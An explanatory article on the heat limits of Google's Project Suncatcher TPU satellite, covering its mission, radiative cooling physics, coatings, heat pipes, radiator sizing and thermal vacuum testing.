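# Heat Limits on Google's Suncatcher TPUs in Orbit

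## The satellite and what it was built to test

Project Suncatcher is a Google research project to run artificial intelligence on solar-powered satellites. Its first prototype, about the size of a refrigerator, reached orbit on 1 October 2026 with four of Google's own AI chips aboard. Google developed it with Planet, a San Francisco company that photographs the Earth from space, and hopes to keep it working for a year. The chips can run only for short periods, but reports differ on how long and why. NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) gives a limit of 15 minutes at a time and attributes it to heat, while Stanciuc's *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (2026) gives about 20 minutes for one chip at a time and attributes it to the power supply.

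The chip is the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, which Google designs for machine learning and already uses in its data centers. It handles a much narrower range of tasks than an ordinary processor. Most of its circuitry multiplies large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in training and running a neural network. On the ground, air and water carry away the heat this produces, but a satellite has neither around it.

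### Why Google wants computing in orbit

On 4 November 2025, Google announced a project to build a network of solar-powered satellites carrying TPUs, calling it a "moonshot", its usual term for a long-odds project (Google, 2025). Travis Beals, the senior director at Google who leads the work, set out the design the same day in a longer post, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*. The attraction of orbit is sunlight, because in the right orbit a solar panel can produce up to eight times as much as the same panel on Earth, according to Beals (2025).

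A rough calculation supports this, at least as an upper limit. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre facing it. That adds up to nearly 33 kilowatt-hours over 24 hours without night or cloud, while a square metre of ground in a fairly sunny place gets perhaps four or five. Beals also pointed out that the Sun emits more than 100 trillion times as much power as humanity's total electricity production, but this is not much help to an engineer because a satellite collects only the sunlight that falls on its own panels.

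Google's motive also comes from conditions on the ground. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said in May 2026 that demand for AI services exceeded supply, and he expected the company to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on capital projects that year, more than six times the 2022 figure. NPR reported those numbers and noted the growing opposition to power-hungry data centers. According to Fortune, Pichai has told interviewers that space will look like a more normal place to build data centers in "a decade or so". The Express Tribune's *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026) listed electricity grids, land and cooling systems among the burdens that computing in orbit might ease, although cooling is also one of the hardest parts of computing in space.

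Most satellites in low orbit spend up to about 35 minutes of every lap in the Earth's shadow and need a battery big enough to get through it. The design in Beals's 2025 post gets near-constant sunlight from a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, a path over the polar regions that follows the line between day and night. The satellite is always above places where the Sun is rising or setting, so its panels can face the Sun all the way round. To stay on that line through the seasons, the orbit has to turn by just under one degree a day, and the pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns it without any fuel. Some shadow remains around one of the solstices. NPR also described the prototype's orbit as sun-synchronous, with the panels almost never in the shade, and added that this spares the satellite from carrying heavy batteries.

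### What flew

The satellite's solar panels generate up to 1 kilowatt, according to Stanciuc, citing TechCrunch. That is about what a small microwave oven draws, and the TPUs can use only what is left after powering the radio, the onboard computer and the pointing system. Omar Sanseviero, who works on Google's Gemma models, wrote that the AI ran on stored solar energy, so the satellite evidently has a battery, though the orbit allows a light one.

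A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second, so a 1-kilowatt supply delivers 600,000 joules in ten minutes. A chip on a satellite can draw more watts than the solar panels supply until the battery runs down. It can also give off more watts of heat than the spacecraft can shed until the hardware gets too hot. In either case the run has to stop, and the next one has to wait until the battery has charged or the metal has cooled.

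The duty cycle of this stop-and-start operation is the share of time that the chips are running. A chip that runs for ten minutes at a time has a duty cycle of 10 percent if it starts a run every hundred minutes, and 50 percent if it starts one every twenty. How much computing a satellite does in a day therefore depends on the wait between runs as well as their length.

The satellite runs Gemma 4, one of Google's open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. The model answers simple queries. Because it runs on board, the satellite only has to receive the prompt and send back the answer, which for text is very little data.

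Beals called the flight "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space at all. The satellite is not a data center, and Google has not presented it as one. Google told Reuters that the purpose is to gather data in orbit and find the points where things fail, according to Geo News' *Google plans first test of AI chips in space under Project Suncatcher* (2026). The mission tests how the hardware withstands launch, radiation, and extreme temperatures, including how well a cooling system of heat pipes and radiators works.

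Google first tested all of these on the ground. Its team shook the satellite on three axes to imitate a launch. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a launch subjects the whole spacecraft to up to 10 times the force of gravity, and single parts such as the TPUs to 50 to 100 times. The team also ran AI workloads on TPUs in a proton beam. In the beam tests Beals described in 2025, the memory was the most sensitive part, and it began to malfunction only at nearly three times the radiation dose Google expects a shielded chip to collect in five years.

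To test for temperature, Google used a thermal vacuum chamber, which reproduces the vacuum and the hot and cold of space. The News International's *Google's AI Satellite Prototype Launches on SpaceX October 1* (2026) reported that the TPUs went through it before the flight, and NPR published Google's photograph of the satellite's own test. Google's engineers therefore presumably had a fair idea before launch of how warm the chips would get. The year in orbit exposes the same chips to heat and radiation at once, with no way to repair them.

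### From announcement to first answer

In November 2025, Google planned to launch two prototype satellites with Planet by early 2027 to test both TPUs in space and laser links between spacecraft. It has since launched a single satellite instead, some months ahead of that date, to test the chips. A pair to test the links is due in 2027.

On 24 September 2026, Beals (2026) described the first flight, its hardware tests and the cooling work in *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space*. Google called cooling the chips "a crucial research challenge" in the post. A week later, a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket carried the prototype satellite from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on Transporter-18, a rideshare mission that launches many customers' satellites on one rocket. Beals (2026) announced the launch the same day in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*.

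The TPUs did not start work at once. Planet had the task of getting the satellite up and running, after which Google would switch on the chips and test them, and the checks took about three weeks. On 30 October Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, reported that the project had reached its "Hello World" milestone that week. (Programmers traditionally make a new system print those two words to show that it works.)

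Gemma 4's first response was a haiku. Google's team sent the prompt while the satellite passed over a ground station, asking the model to write as a TPU orbiting the Earth, and the poem came down as the satellite flew over Svalbard, the Norwegian islands in the high Arctic. It read: "Blue marble below / Data streams in silent grace / Starlight feeds my core." The team then asked for limericks about space and reports on the state of the satellite's systems. A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that the satellite was working normally.

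Google called this the first AI response from a "data center class TPU" in orbit. The claim is specific to TPUs. Starcloud, a startup that also wants to build orbital data centers, had already run one of Google's language models in space on an Nvidia H100, another data center chip, aboard a satellite launched in November 2025.

The haiku shows that at least one TPU survived the launch, that the power system can start it up, and that prompts and answers get through. It provides almost no evidence about heat, because three lines of verse take a chip of this kind only a few seconds, far too little work to bring the hardware anywhere near its highest safe temperature. Two days after the announcement, Stanciuc wrote that Google would do the heat and radiation tests next.

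Radiation can flip a bit in a chip's memory without anyone noticing, and the computation then continues with the wrong number. Google's ground tests suggested that this matters less for running a finished model than for training one. That seems reasonable, because a flipped bit during a query may spoil one answer, while one during training can affect everything the model learns afterwards. The prototype only runs a finished model, which is the less sensitive of the two tasks.

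### The satellites that come next

If the chips withstand the test, Google plans to launch the two linked satellites in 2027. Planet is building these as well. They will generate more power than the prototype, and their main purpose is to test the laser links.

Google needs the links because large AI jobs run across more chips than one satellite can hold, and those chips constantly exchange results. It imagines each satellite in a future cluster carrying dozens of TPUs, far fewer than such jobs use. Cables connect the chips in a data center on the ground. Beals estimated in 2025 that the satellites would need connections of tens of terabits per second to match one. By then his team had reached 0.8 terabits per second in each direction with a single pair of transceivers in the laboratory.

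Distance is the main obstacle to faster laser links between satellites. The light reaching the receiver falls with the square of the distance, so halving the distance quadruples the signal, and satellites need to fly very close together to get a fast link. Google's worked example has 81 satellites at an altitude of 650 kilometres, all within one kilometre of the cluster's center and some only 100 to 200 metres apart. Each laser has to stay on target throughout, with an accuracy Google compares to hitting a coin from miles away while moving.

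On 19 November 2026, Beals (2026) announced a much larger flight in *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket is to carry several Suncatcher satellites in the first quarter of 2029, again into an orbit with almost continuous sunlight. The Express Tribune reported that each satellite will have about as much computing capacity as a rack of servers in a conventional data center. A rack of AI servers draws many times the prototype's single kilowatt, and nearly all of that power becomes heat that the satellite must shed.

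## Why a satellite can lose heat only by radiation

A chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, so one that draws 200 watts gives off about 200 watts of heat. In SpaceDaily's *Staying Cool on the ISS* (2001), the NASA engineer Gene Ungar compared the International Space Station to a very well insulated house with no air-conditioning, where almost every watt that arrives through the wires ends up as heat. The heat load is the amount of heat, in watts, that a cooling system has to remove.

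### Conduction, convection and radiation

Conduction moves heat through a solid, or between two things that touch. The flow increases with the temperature difference and the thickness of the path, and decreases with the path's length. In *ENAE 691 Satellite Design Thermal Control*, a lecture for University of Maryland students, NASA engineer Cottingham (2023) calculates the heat flow through an aluminum bar about 10 centimetres long and 13 by 6 millimetres across. With one end 30 degrees warmer than the other, the bar carries 2.9 watts. Although aluminum is a good conductor, moving 300 watts across the same temperature difference would take about a hundred such bars.

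Convection moves heat by moving a fluid. Air next to a warm surface heats up and drifts away, and cooler air replaces it. In Cottingham's example, a 3-square-metre panel has to shed 200 watts in a room at 20°C, and still air alone keeps it at about 33°C. A data center removes heat far more effectively by blowing air or pumping water past the chips and using thin metal fins to fit a large surface into a small space.

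Radiation needs no material, so the Sun can heat the Earth across empty space. Anything warmer than absolute zero gives off electromagnetic waves. At everyday temperatures most of these are infrared, which people cannot see but can feel as warmth in front of a fire.

A satellite in orbit touches nothing and has no air flowing past it, so conduction and convection can't carry heat beyond its outer surface. Inside, conduction carries heat from the electronics through their mountings to the outer panels. Convection also works inside if the spacecraft brings its own fluid. The space station, for example, pumps water past its equipment, and the water passes the heat to a loop of ammonia that runs through radiators on the outside, which are panels that shed heat as infrared light. Heat that reaches the outer surface can leave only by radiation, unless the spacecraft ejects material that carries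 it away.

### Boiling a coolant away

Turning a kilogram of water into vapor takes about 2.5 million joules of heat, which the vapor carries away if it escapes into space. The Mercury and Gemini capsules and the Apollo command module had water boilers that worked this way, and the Apollo spacesuit used a porous plate in which ice turned straight into vapor.

A spacecraft that cools itself with water eventually runs out of it. Nason, Wierum and Yanosy report in *Challenges in the Development of the Orbiter Active Thermal Control Subsystem* that cooling the Space Shuttle with water alone for seven days, at its highest heat load, would have taken about 16,400 pounds (7,400 kilograms). The fuel cells, which make water as they generate electricity, would have provided only 2,400 pounds, and the rest would have had to be launched with the Shuttle. Nason and colleagues call radiators the "obvious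 choice" for cooling the Shuttle in orbit.

The Shuttle still vented coolant when its radiators could not remove enough heat. It sprayed water onto warm metal walls during the later part of the climb and again on the way down, when the radiators were inside the closed payload bay. Water boils at too high a temperature in thick air to provide the cooling needed, so the Shuttle switched to boiling ammonia for the last ten minutes of the flight and until a ground crew connected outside cooling. A kilogram of ammonia absorbs only about half as much heat as a kilogram of water, but this mattered little over 20 to 25 minutes.

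By the same arithmetic, a small computing satellite with a steady heat load of 1 kilowatt would use up about 35 kilograms of water a day, or nearly 13 tonnes a year. A fifteen-minute run at 1 kilowatt produces 900,000 joules, which a little over a third of a litre of water could carry away. But ten such runs a day would still use about 1.3 tonnes a year, and nobody can refill the tank. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's design as using heat pipes and radiators, neither of which uses anything up.

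### How much heat a surface radiates

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a warm surface radiates:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

- P is the power, in watts.
- ε (epsilon) is the emissivity of the surface: how well it radiates, from 0 to 1, compared with a perfect radiator at the same temperature.
- σ (sigma) is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. It is the same for every surface.
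- A is the radiating area, in square metres.
- T is the temperature of the surface in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero. Water freezes at 273 kelvins (K).

At 300 K (27°C), a perfect radiator emits 459 watts per square metre, which is σ multiplied by 300 to the fourth power (8.1 billion). One side of a panel with an emissivity of 0.9 emits nine-tenths of that, about 413 watts per square metre. At 350 K (77°C), it emits 766 watts per square metre. Shedding 1 kilowatt from one side therefore takes about 2.4 square metres at 300 K and 1.3 at 350 K. These figures assume that the panel absorbs no heat from outside, which is never true near the Earth.

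Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so heating a radiator from 300 to 350 K (77°C), an increase of one sixth, raises the power it radiates by 85 percent. Engineers would therefore like to run radiators as hot as possible, but heat only flows from warmer to cooler things, so a radiator is always somewhat cooler than the chips it cools. Other parts of a satellite also tolerate less heat. Cottingham lists typical operating ranges of 0 to 15°C for batteries and up to about 60°C for the onboard computer, so engineers would have to insulate both from a panel at 77°C.

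Emissivity also matters, and bare metal radiates very poorly. The University of Hawaii's *Fundamentals of Heat Transfer*, a chapter of a spacecraft textbook, lists the emissivity of highly polished aluminum as around 0.05. At 300 K, a polished panel would radiate only about 23 watts per square metre, so shedding a kilowatt would take more than 40 square metres. Anodizing the aluminum, which grows an oxide layer on it, raises its emissivity to 0.77.

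The law also explains why a chip cannot cool itself by radiating from its own surface. If the exposed face of a chip measured 50 square centimetres and radiated as efficiently as the panel above, it would give off less than 4 watts at 350 K. The heat has to spread over an area hundreds of times larger before it can leave at a useful rate.

Fins work well in air but are of little use on a satellite. Two fins side by side radiate mostly at each other, and each absorbs what the other gives off. How much heat a surface sheds depends on how much open sky it faces. Engineers express this as a view factor, the fraction of the radiation leaving one surface that reaches another. A flat panel with nothing in front of it has a view factor of 1 to space, and folding it into fins adds metal but does not expose the panel to any more sky.

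### If space is so cold, why is cooling hard?

Space is extremely cold in a sense, so people often argue that keeping a computer cool there should be easy. Christian and Barbier's *Space Physics*, a page of answers from NASA scientists, gives the temperature of space as about 2.7 K. That is the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and an object far from any star would eventually cool to it.

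A warm object cools quickly if it touches something colder or if a fluid carries its heat away. In a vacuum neither can happen, so the object cools slowly, by radiation alone. West Texas A&M University's *Science Questions with Surprising Answers* (2012) gives the example of a person in the shade in space without a suit, who would not freeze instantly as people do in films. A thermos flask works on the same principle. The vacuum between its walls keeps coffee hot for hours by blocking conduction and convection, and a silvery coating on the walls reduces heat loss by radiation.

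The objection is partly right, because a bare warm panel in the shade in space loses heat several times faster than the same panel in a room with still air. At 300 K, the panel radiates 413 watts per square metre in either place. In a room at 20°C, the walls radiate about 376 back, so the panel loses only 37 watts per square metre by radiation and about another 35 to the air. In deep space, the panel receives only about three millionths of a watt per square metre from the sky, so it loses essentially the full 413.

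But data centers don't rely on still air. Their operators can add fans, fins, pumps and colder water until heat leaves as fast as the chips produce it. A satellite has no comparable way to increase the heat leaving each square metre of its radiator. Once the surface emits well and has a clear view of the sky, it can shed more heat only by running hotter. When the temperature can't be raised any further, the satellite needs a larger radiator.

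### Heat from the Sun and the Earth

A satellite near the Earth is also a long way from being in deep space. NASA's guide to small spacecraft sets out the balance that decides a satellite's temperature, which in words is:

direct sunlight + sunlight reflected by the Earth + infrared from the Earth + heat from the electronics = heat stored + heat radiated

If the left side is larger than the heat radiated, the satellite stores the difference and warms up. As it warms, it radiates more, until the two sides match again or a component overheats.

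Direct sunlight is usually the largest outside source of heat, at about 1,361 watts per square metre. It varies by around 3.5 percent either way over the year because the Earth's orbit is slightly oval. The amount that becomes heat depends on the surface's solar absorptance, the fraction of incoming sunlight it absorbs. A white panel with an absorptance of 0.2 absorbs about 272 watts per square metre when it faces the Sun.

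At 300 K, each square metre of that panel radiates 413 watts and absorbs 272 watts of sunlight, which leaves about 141 watts for the chips' heat. Shedding a kilowatt therefore takes 7.1 square metres, compared with 2.4 if the panel absorbed no sunlight. A hotter panel loses a smaller share of its capacity to sunlight, because it radiates more but absorbs the same amount. At 350 K, each square metre could shed 494 watts of chip heat, so a kilowatt would take about 2 square metres.

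The Earth heats a satellite with reflected sunlight, roughly 25 to 35 percent of what reaches the planet, and with its own infrared radiation. Cottingham puts the infrared at about 239 ± 28 watts per square metre, which corresponds to a surface at -18°C. It varies with cloud cover and the ground below, and weakens with height. At 500 kilometres, a panel facing straight down would receive about 205 watts per square metre and absorb about 185 if its emissivity were 0.9.

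Coatings do little to protect a radiator panel from the Earth's infrared. A surface that emits infrared well absorbs it equally well, so lowering the panel's emissivity to keep out the Earth's heat would also keep in the satellite's own. The solution is to point the panel away from the Earth.

### Coatings that reflect sunlight and emit infrared

Sunlight is easier to keep out because its wavelengths differ from those the panel emits. Nearly all of its energy is at wavelengths shorter than about 3 micrometres, while a panel at 300 K radiates almost entirely at longer ones. A material can therefore reflect most sunlight and still be a nearly perfect emitter at the longer wavelengths. White paint, for example, reflects most sunlight but emits infrared about as well as black paint does.

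Another common radiator coating is a thin Teflon film backed with silver. Sunlight passes through the Teflon and the silver reflects it back out, while the Teflon emits infrared. The table applies the Stefan-Boltzmann law to one square metre at 300 K, using typical values from the University of Hawaii textbook and leaving out heat from the Earth.

| Surface | Solar absorptance | Emissivity | Watts radiated | Watts absorbed facing the Sun | Watts to spare |
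|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Teflon | 0.08 | 0.80 | 367 | 109 | 258 |
| White paint | 0.20 | 0.92 | 423 | 272 | 151 |
| Aluminized Kapton (a plastic film) | 0.38 | 0.67 | 308 | 517 | -209 |
| Black paint | 0.92 | 0.89 | 409 | 1,252 | -843 |

A negative number means that the panel absorbs more heat from the Sun than it can radiate at this temperature, so it heats the satellite. Silver Teflon is the best of the four in full sunlight. In the shade, where absorptance doesn't matter, white and black paint are both better because they have higher emissivity.

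These values are for new material, and coatings degrade with age. In low orbit, they are damaged by oxygen atoms from the upper atmosphere, ultraviolet light and cosmic rays. NASA warns that the resulting darkening can raise solar absorptance substantially, and tells engineers to size radiators for the coating's condition at the end of the mission. Vapors from the satellite's own materials can also settle on a coating and darken it, with almost no effect on emissivity.

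A little darkening is a serious problem for a radiator in sunlight. At 300 K, the panel with an emissivity of 0.9 can no longer remove heat from the satellite once its absorptance reaches 0.30. A white surface that started at 0.2 would reach that point when its absorptance had risen by half. In the shade, the same surface could turn quite grey and still remove as much heat as before.

### Turning radiators away from the Sun

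The surest way to keep sunlight off a radiator is to turn it edge-on to the Sun. The sunlight a flat panel catches is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the Sun and a line straight out from the panel, so it is greatest when the panel is face-on (0 degrees) and falls to zero on both faces when the panel is edge-on (90 degrees). If the panel is 5 degrees away from edge-on, a white surface absorbs only about 24 watts per square metre on the sunlit side, compared with 272 face-on.

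An edge-on panel can also radiate from both faces. At 300 K, each square metre of panel then radiates up to 827 watts, before subtracting any heat absorbed from the Earth. Using both faces saves weight as well as space because they share one sheet of metal.

In most low orbits, keeping this up takes some effort. The satellite circles the Earth about every hour and a half, and if it keeps one side towards the ground, sunlight moves across its other sides on each orbit. On the many Earth-observation satellites that cross the equator in mid-morning, the side away from the Sun makes the best radiator, according to Cottingham, but it doesn't have room for everything. The front and back get strong sunlight near the poles, and the top gets it near the equator.

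A dawn-dusk orbit makes it much simpler to keep a radiator edge-on to the Sun, because the Sun stays to one side of the satellite's path instead of passing overhead. The side of the satellite opposite the solar panels stays in shade, and a radiator that extends straight back from the panels remains edge-on for the whole orbit without a motor to turn it. The Sun's direction shifts by up to about 30 degrees over the year because the Earth's axis is tilted, but the satellite can follow it by turning slightly from day to day.

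The shaded side also gets less heat from the Earth. A panel there faces sideways, so the Earth fills only about 28 percent of its field of view at 500 kilometres, based on the University of Hawaii's figure for that angle. The part of the Earth in view is mostly the night side, which reflects almost no sunlight. The panel absorbs about 60 watts of infrared per square metre, so at 300 K it can shed a net 353 watts per square metre, and shedding a kilowatt takes about 2.8 square metres. On the sunny side, the same white panel could shed only about 81 watts per square metre after accounting for heat from the Sun and the Earth's infrared, so it would need more than 12 square metres.

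Any other object in a radiator's view blocks part of the sky. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that satellites in a cluster could block one another's outgoing heat if they flew closer together than in the 81-satellite example. At the spacing in that example, the effect should be tiny, because a neighbor 10 metres square and 100 metres away would fill about 0.3 percent of a radiator's view.

The satellite's own solar panels are a bigger problem, because they are close and hot. Cottingham calculates that a black plate facing the Sun, free to radiate from both sides, settles at 58°C. If a square radiator is joined at right angles to a solar panel of the same size, the panel's warm back fills about a fifth of the radiator's view. The radiator could absorb roughly 100 watts per square metre from the panel, more than it gets from the Earth. Engineers can put insulation between the two, but the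 panel also cools itself through its back, so covering that side would make it run hotter and produce less electricity. Leaving a gap between them avoids this but makes the satellite larger.

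## How Google moves heat from the chips to space

A TPU is too small to radiate its own heat, so the satellite has to carry the heat to a radiator. In the November 2025 paper, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed using heat pipes, sealed tubes that carry heat by evaporating a fluid at one end and condensing it at the other. They listed a thermal management system among the main ingredients of an orbital data center, but they presented no results on cooling, only on laser links, orbits, radiation and launch costs. They called cooling TPUs in a vacuum "a critical optimization challenge" and left it to later missions. Their system would operate at "nominal temperatures", presumably those the chips run at on Earth, so Google was not counting on hotter chips to make the radiators smaller.

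By September 2026, Google had a finished satellite. Beals outlined some of the cooling approaches the team was working on, and NPR highlighted one that uses pipes and radiators to draw heat away from the chips. The prototype carries this kind of system. More efficient cooling is still a research topic, as is a more distant idea from the 2025 paper, a satellite that combines the chips, radiator and solar panel in one structure.

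### From the chip to the heat pipe

The standard TPU system that Google tested in a proton beam had a large heatsink on top of the chip and a smaller one of copper or aluminum underneath. A heatsink works by warming the air around it. There is no air in space, so on a satellite a solid metal path has to carry the heat from the chip to the heat pipes.

The first obstacle is the joint between the chip and the metal. Even flat surfaces are microscopically rough, so they touch only at their high points when pressed together. On Earth, air in the gaps carries some of the heat across. In a vacuum the gaps are empty, so a dry joint conducts heat much worse than it does in air.

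Engineers therefore fill the gaps with a thermal interface material, such as a paste, a soft pad or a thin sheet of metal. If a chip gives off 200 watts through 8 square centimetres, a layer of good paste a tenth of a millimetre thick would be about 5 degrees warmer on the chip's side than on the other. If the paste resisted heat five times as much because it had dried out or pulled away as the parts warmed and cooled, the difference would be about 25 degrees.

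Agüera y Arcas and colleagues considered advanced materials like this essential for moving large heat loads off the chips. The material also has to survive the shaking of launch and give off very little vapor, which could darken the radiator's coating.

### How a heat pipe works

A heat pipe is a sealed metal tube that contains a small amount of fluid and no air. On satellites, the tube is usually aluminum and the fluid ammonia. Some of the ammonia is liquid and the rest is vapor, and because there is no air in the tube, even a little extra warmth makes more of the liquid evaporate. The inside wall has a wick, which can be a mesh, a layer of fused metal powder or fine grooves in the metal.

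When the chip warms one end of the tube, liquid evaporates there and absorbs heat. The evaporation slightly raises the pressure at that end, which pushes vapor towards the other end. There the vapor condenses on a wall that the radiator keeps cooler and gives up the heat.

The wick brings the liquid back the way a paper towel soaks up a spill. Evaporation at the warm end makes the liquid sink deeper into the grooves, so its surface curves more sharply there than at the cool end. Surface tension then pulls more liquid along the grooves to the warm end, and the cycle continues as long as one end is warmer than the other.

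Evaporating a kilogram of ammonia at room temperature takes about 1.2 million joules, so a pipe can carry 200 watts by evaporating only a sixth of a gram per second. The vapor needs very little pressure to move, and the pipe is at almost the same temperature along its length. Most of the temperature drop, typically about 10 degrees, occurs where the heat enters and leaves. A solid aluminum rod half a metre long and 13 millimetres thick couldn't carry the same 200 watts, because one end would have to be more than 3,000 degrees hotter than the other and aluminum melts at 660°C.

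This cycle works without gravity, and in some ways works better, because the wick has to overcome only friction in the fluid, not the liquid's weight. Engineers at Los Alamos first put a heat pipe in orbit in 1967, and communications satellites have used them for decades. The prototype is a test of whether heat pipes can also cool a data center chip, an unfamiliar heat source that produces a lot of heat in a very small area.

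### What limits the heat a pipe can carry

A wick pulls liquid only weakly. In grooves half a millimetre wide, the surface tension of ammonia can produce a pressure of about 84 pascals, less than a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. This pressure has to overcome the friction of the liquid flowing one way and the vapor flowing the other, and both flows get faster as the heat load rises. Above a certain load, the wick can't return liquid as fast as it evaporates. The warm end then dries out, and its temperature climbs quickly because there is no liquid left to evaporate.

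Engineers call this the capillary limit. It depends on distance as well as power, so they usually state it in watt-metres. A pipe rated at 100 watt-metres can carry 200 watts over half a metre, or 100 watts over a metre. Finer grooves would pull the liquid harder but also resist its flow more, so each pipe has a best groove size.

Too much heat in one place can make a heat pipe fail well below its capillary limit, because bubbles form inside the wick and keep the liquid out. This is a particular risk with a chip that gives off 25 watts per square centimetre, as in the example above. A thick metal plate between the chip and the pipes helps by spreading the heat over a longer stretch of pipe or several pipes side by side, but it adds weight and increases the temperature difference between the chip and the pipes by a few degrees.

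Heat pipes in laptops usually contain water because it takes up about twice as much heat per kilogram as ammonia and has about three times the surface tension. But water freezes at 0°C, and a radiator facing away from the Sun can get much colder than that when the chips are off. Ammonia stays liquid down to -78°C. It needs a stronger tube because its vapor pressure is about 10 atmospheres at room temperature and 26 at 60°C.

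### Why the radiator is cooler than the chip

The temperature falls at every step between the chip and the radiator. The table shows these drops for 200 watts of heat from a chip at 85°C. They are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the drops on Google's satellite could be quite different.

| Place | Drop from the previous place | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest part of the chip | – | 85°C |
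| Metal plate, beyond the silicon and the paste | 10 degrees | 75°C |
| Vapor in the heat pipe | 10 degrees | 65°C |
| Radiator panel beside the pipe | 5 degrees | 60°C |
| Radiator panel on average | 10 degrees | 50°C |

At 50°C, one side of a panel with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 556 watts per square metre. On the shaded side of a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, it would also absorb about 60 watts per square metre from the Earth, leaving just under 500 for the chip's heat. Shedding 200 watts would therefore take about 0.40 square metres. If the whole panel could be as hot as the chip, 0.26 square metres would be enough.

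The 35 degrees lost on the way therefore make the radiator 57 percent larger. Around 50°C, each further degree lost requires about 1.4 percent more area, so a better joint that saves 5 degrees allows a radiator about 7 percent smaller.

This trade is available only before launch, because the radiator's size is fixed once the satellite is in orbit. After that, any extra temperature drop between the chip and the radiator makes the chip hotter. If the paste in the example failed and added another 20 degrees to the drop, the panel would still settle at 50°C, because it would still have 200 watts to shed, but the chip would rise to 105°C. Google would then have to run the chip more slowly or for less time.

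All of this assumes that the chip runs long enough for the temperatures to settle. At the start of a run, much of the heat goes into warming the metal, so a short run may end while the panel is still far below its steady temperature.

### How this differs from cooling TPUs on Earth

Google has used liquid to cool the TPUs in its data centers since the third generation, introduced in 2018. A pump pushes the liquid through narrow channels in a cold plate, a metal block that sits on top of the chip. The liquid then passes its heat through a heat exchanger to a second water circuit, which carries it out of the building. Fans or cooling towers release the heat into the air.

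Water is very good at this. A litre a minute can take 200 watts from a chip while warming by less than 3 degrees.

An ordinary heat pipe has no pump to turn up or switch off. Its flow increases by itself when the chip gives off more heat. After the chip stops, the pipe keeps carrying heat to the cold panel, so the electronics may need heaters to protect them between runs.

A satellite can also use a pumped loop, as the International Space Station does. A pump can push fluid much harder than a wick can pull it, so one loop can collect heat from many chips and carry it to large radiator panels several metres away. However, liquid cooling does little to reduce the radiator area the satellite needs.

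Pumps also use electricity and wear out. In July 2010, a pump failed in one of the space station's two external ammonia loops, and the station lost half of its cooling. Astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace the pump. A computing satellite has no crew, so a failed pump could end its mission unless the satellite carried a spare.

The Decoder's *AI in space requires new cooling tech and cheap rockets* reports that Google relies primarily on passive cooling because it avoids the mechanical failure points of pumps. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote only that heat transport should be "preferably passive", which leaves room for pumps later. Pumps may prove useful because fifty chips at 200 watts each would give off 10 kilowatts, and moving that much heat to distant panels with wicks alone would take a great many pipes.

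### What a thermal vacuum test can show

Before launch, engineers can check most of this chain in a thermal vacuum chamber. They put the satellite inside, pump out the air and cool the walls, usually with liquid nitrogen. A wall at 100 K (-173°C) emits less than 6 watts per square metre, so a warm radiator loses heat almost as fast as it would in deep space. Lamps or electric heaters simulate the heat from the Sun and the Earth.

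In a thermal balance test, the engineers hold these conditions steady until the satellite's temperatures stop changing. They compare the readings with their computer model, correct the model and use it to predict temperatures in conditions that the chamber can't reproduce. They also cycle the satellite between hot and cold several times, which tends to break weak solder joints and loosen badly fitted parts while someone can still repair them.

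The vacuum exposes faults that air would hide, such as a dry joint between a chip and its plate. If the engineers run a TPU in the chamber, they can also measure how quickly it warms up and cools down, which they would need to know to set a safe length for each run.

Gravity complicates ground tests of heat pipes. The 84 pascals from the grooves in the earlier example can hold up a column of liquid ammonia only about 14 millimetres high. Tilting a one-metre pipe by one degree raises one end 17 millimetres above the other. If the warm end is higher, this pipe would fail in the test chamber even though it might work in orbit.

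If the warm end is lower, gravity returns the liquid and the pipe may work well even with a faulty wick. Engineers avoid both errors by testing the pipes almost exactly level. This is difficult on a satellite whose pipes run in several directions, because turning the satellite to level one set may leave another vertical. Engineers may have to test some pipes separately before assembly and rely on calculation for the complete system.

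A test lasting days or weeks is also too short to show much of a slow change, such as a coating darkening over a year in sunlight. This is a good reason to measure temperatures in orbit even if the ground test went perfectly.

Google has said little publicly about its own test. The caption NPR printed with the company's photograph gives no temperatures and doesn't indicate whether the TPUs were running.

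### The weight of the radiators

Beals told NPR that the radiators are among the heaviest components on the prototype. Their weight makes the satellite more expensive to launch, and his team is working on ways to cool the chips more efficiently.

A thinner panel weighs less but spreads heat less well. If heat pipes run 20 centimetres apart along an aluminum sheet 1 millimetre thick, heat has to travel up to 10 centimetres sideways through the metal. At the heat load in the table, the sheet is on average about 10 degrees cooler than the metal beside the pipes. A sheet half as thick would weigh half as much per square metre, but that average difference would double to about 20 degrees, and the panel would need roughly 15 percent more area to radiate the same heat.

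In this example, the thinner sheet makes the radiator lighter as long as the extra area doesn't need much more pipe or a stiffer frame. Placing the pipes closer together helps more with temperature. Halving the spacing cuts the temperature drop to a quarter but doubles the number of pipes. The lightest radiator balances the mass of the sheet against the mass of the pipes, and it must also be stiff enough to survive launch.

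Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggested a more radical design that would combine the computer, radiator and solar panels, much as phone makers have combined many chips into one. Their current design keeps the three separate, as most satellites do. They expect that combining them would be worthwhile if companies eventually built such satellites in very large numbers.

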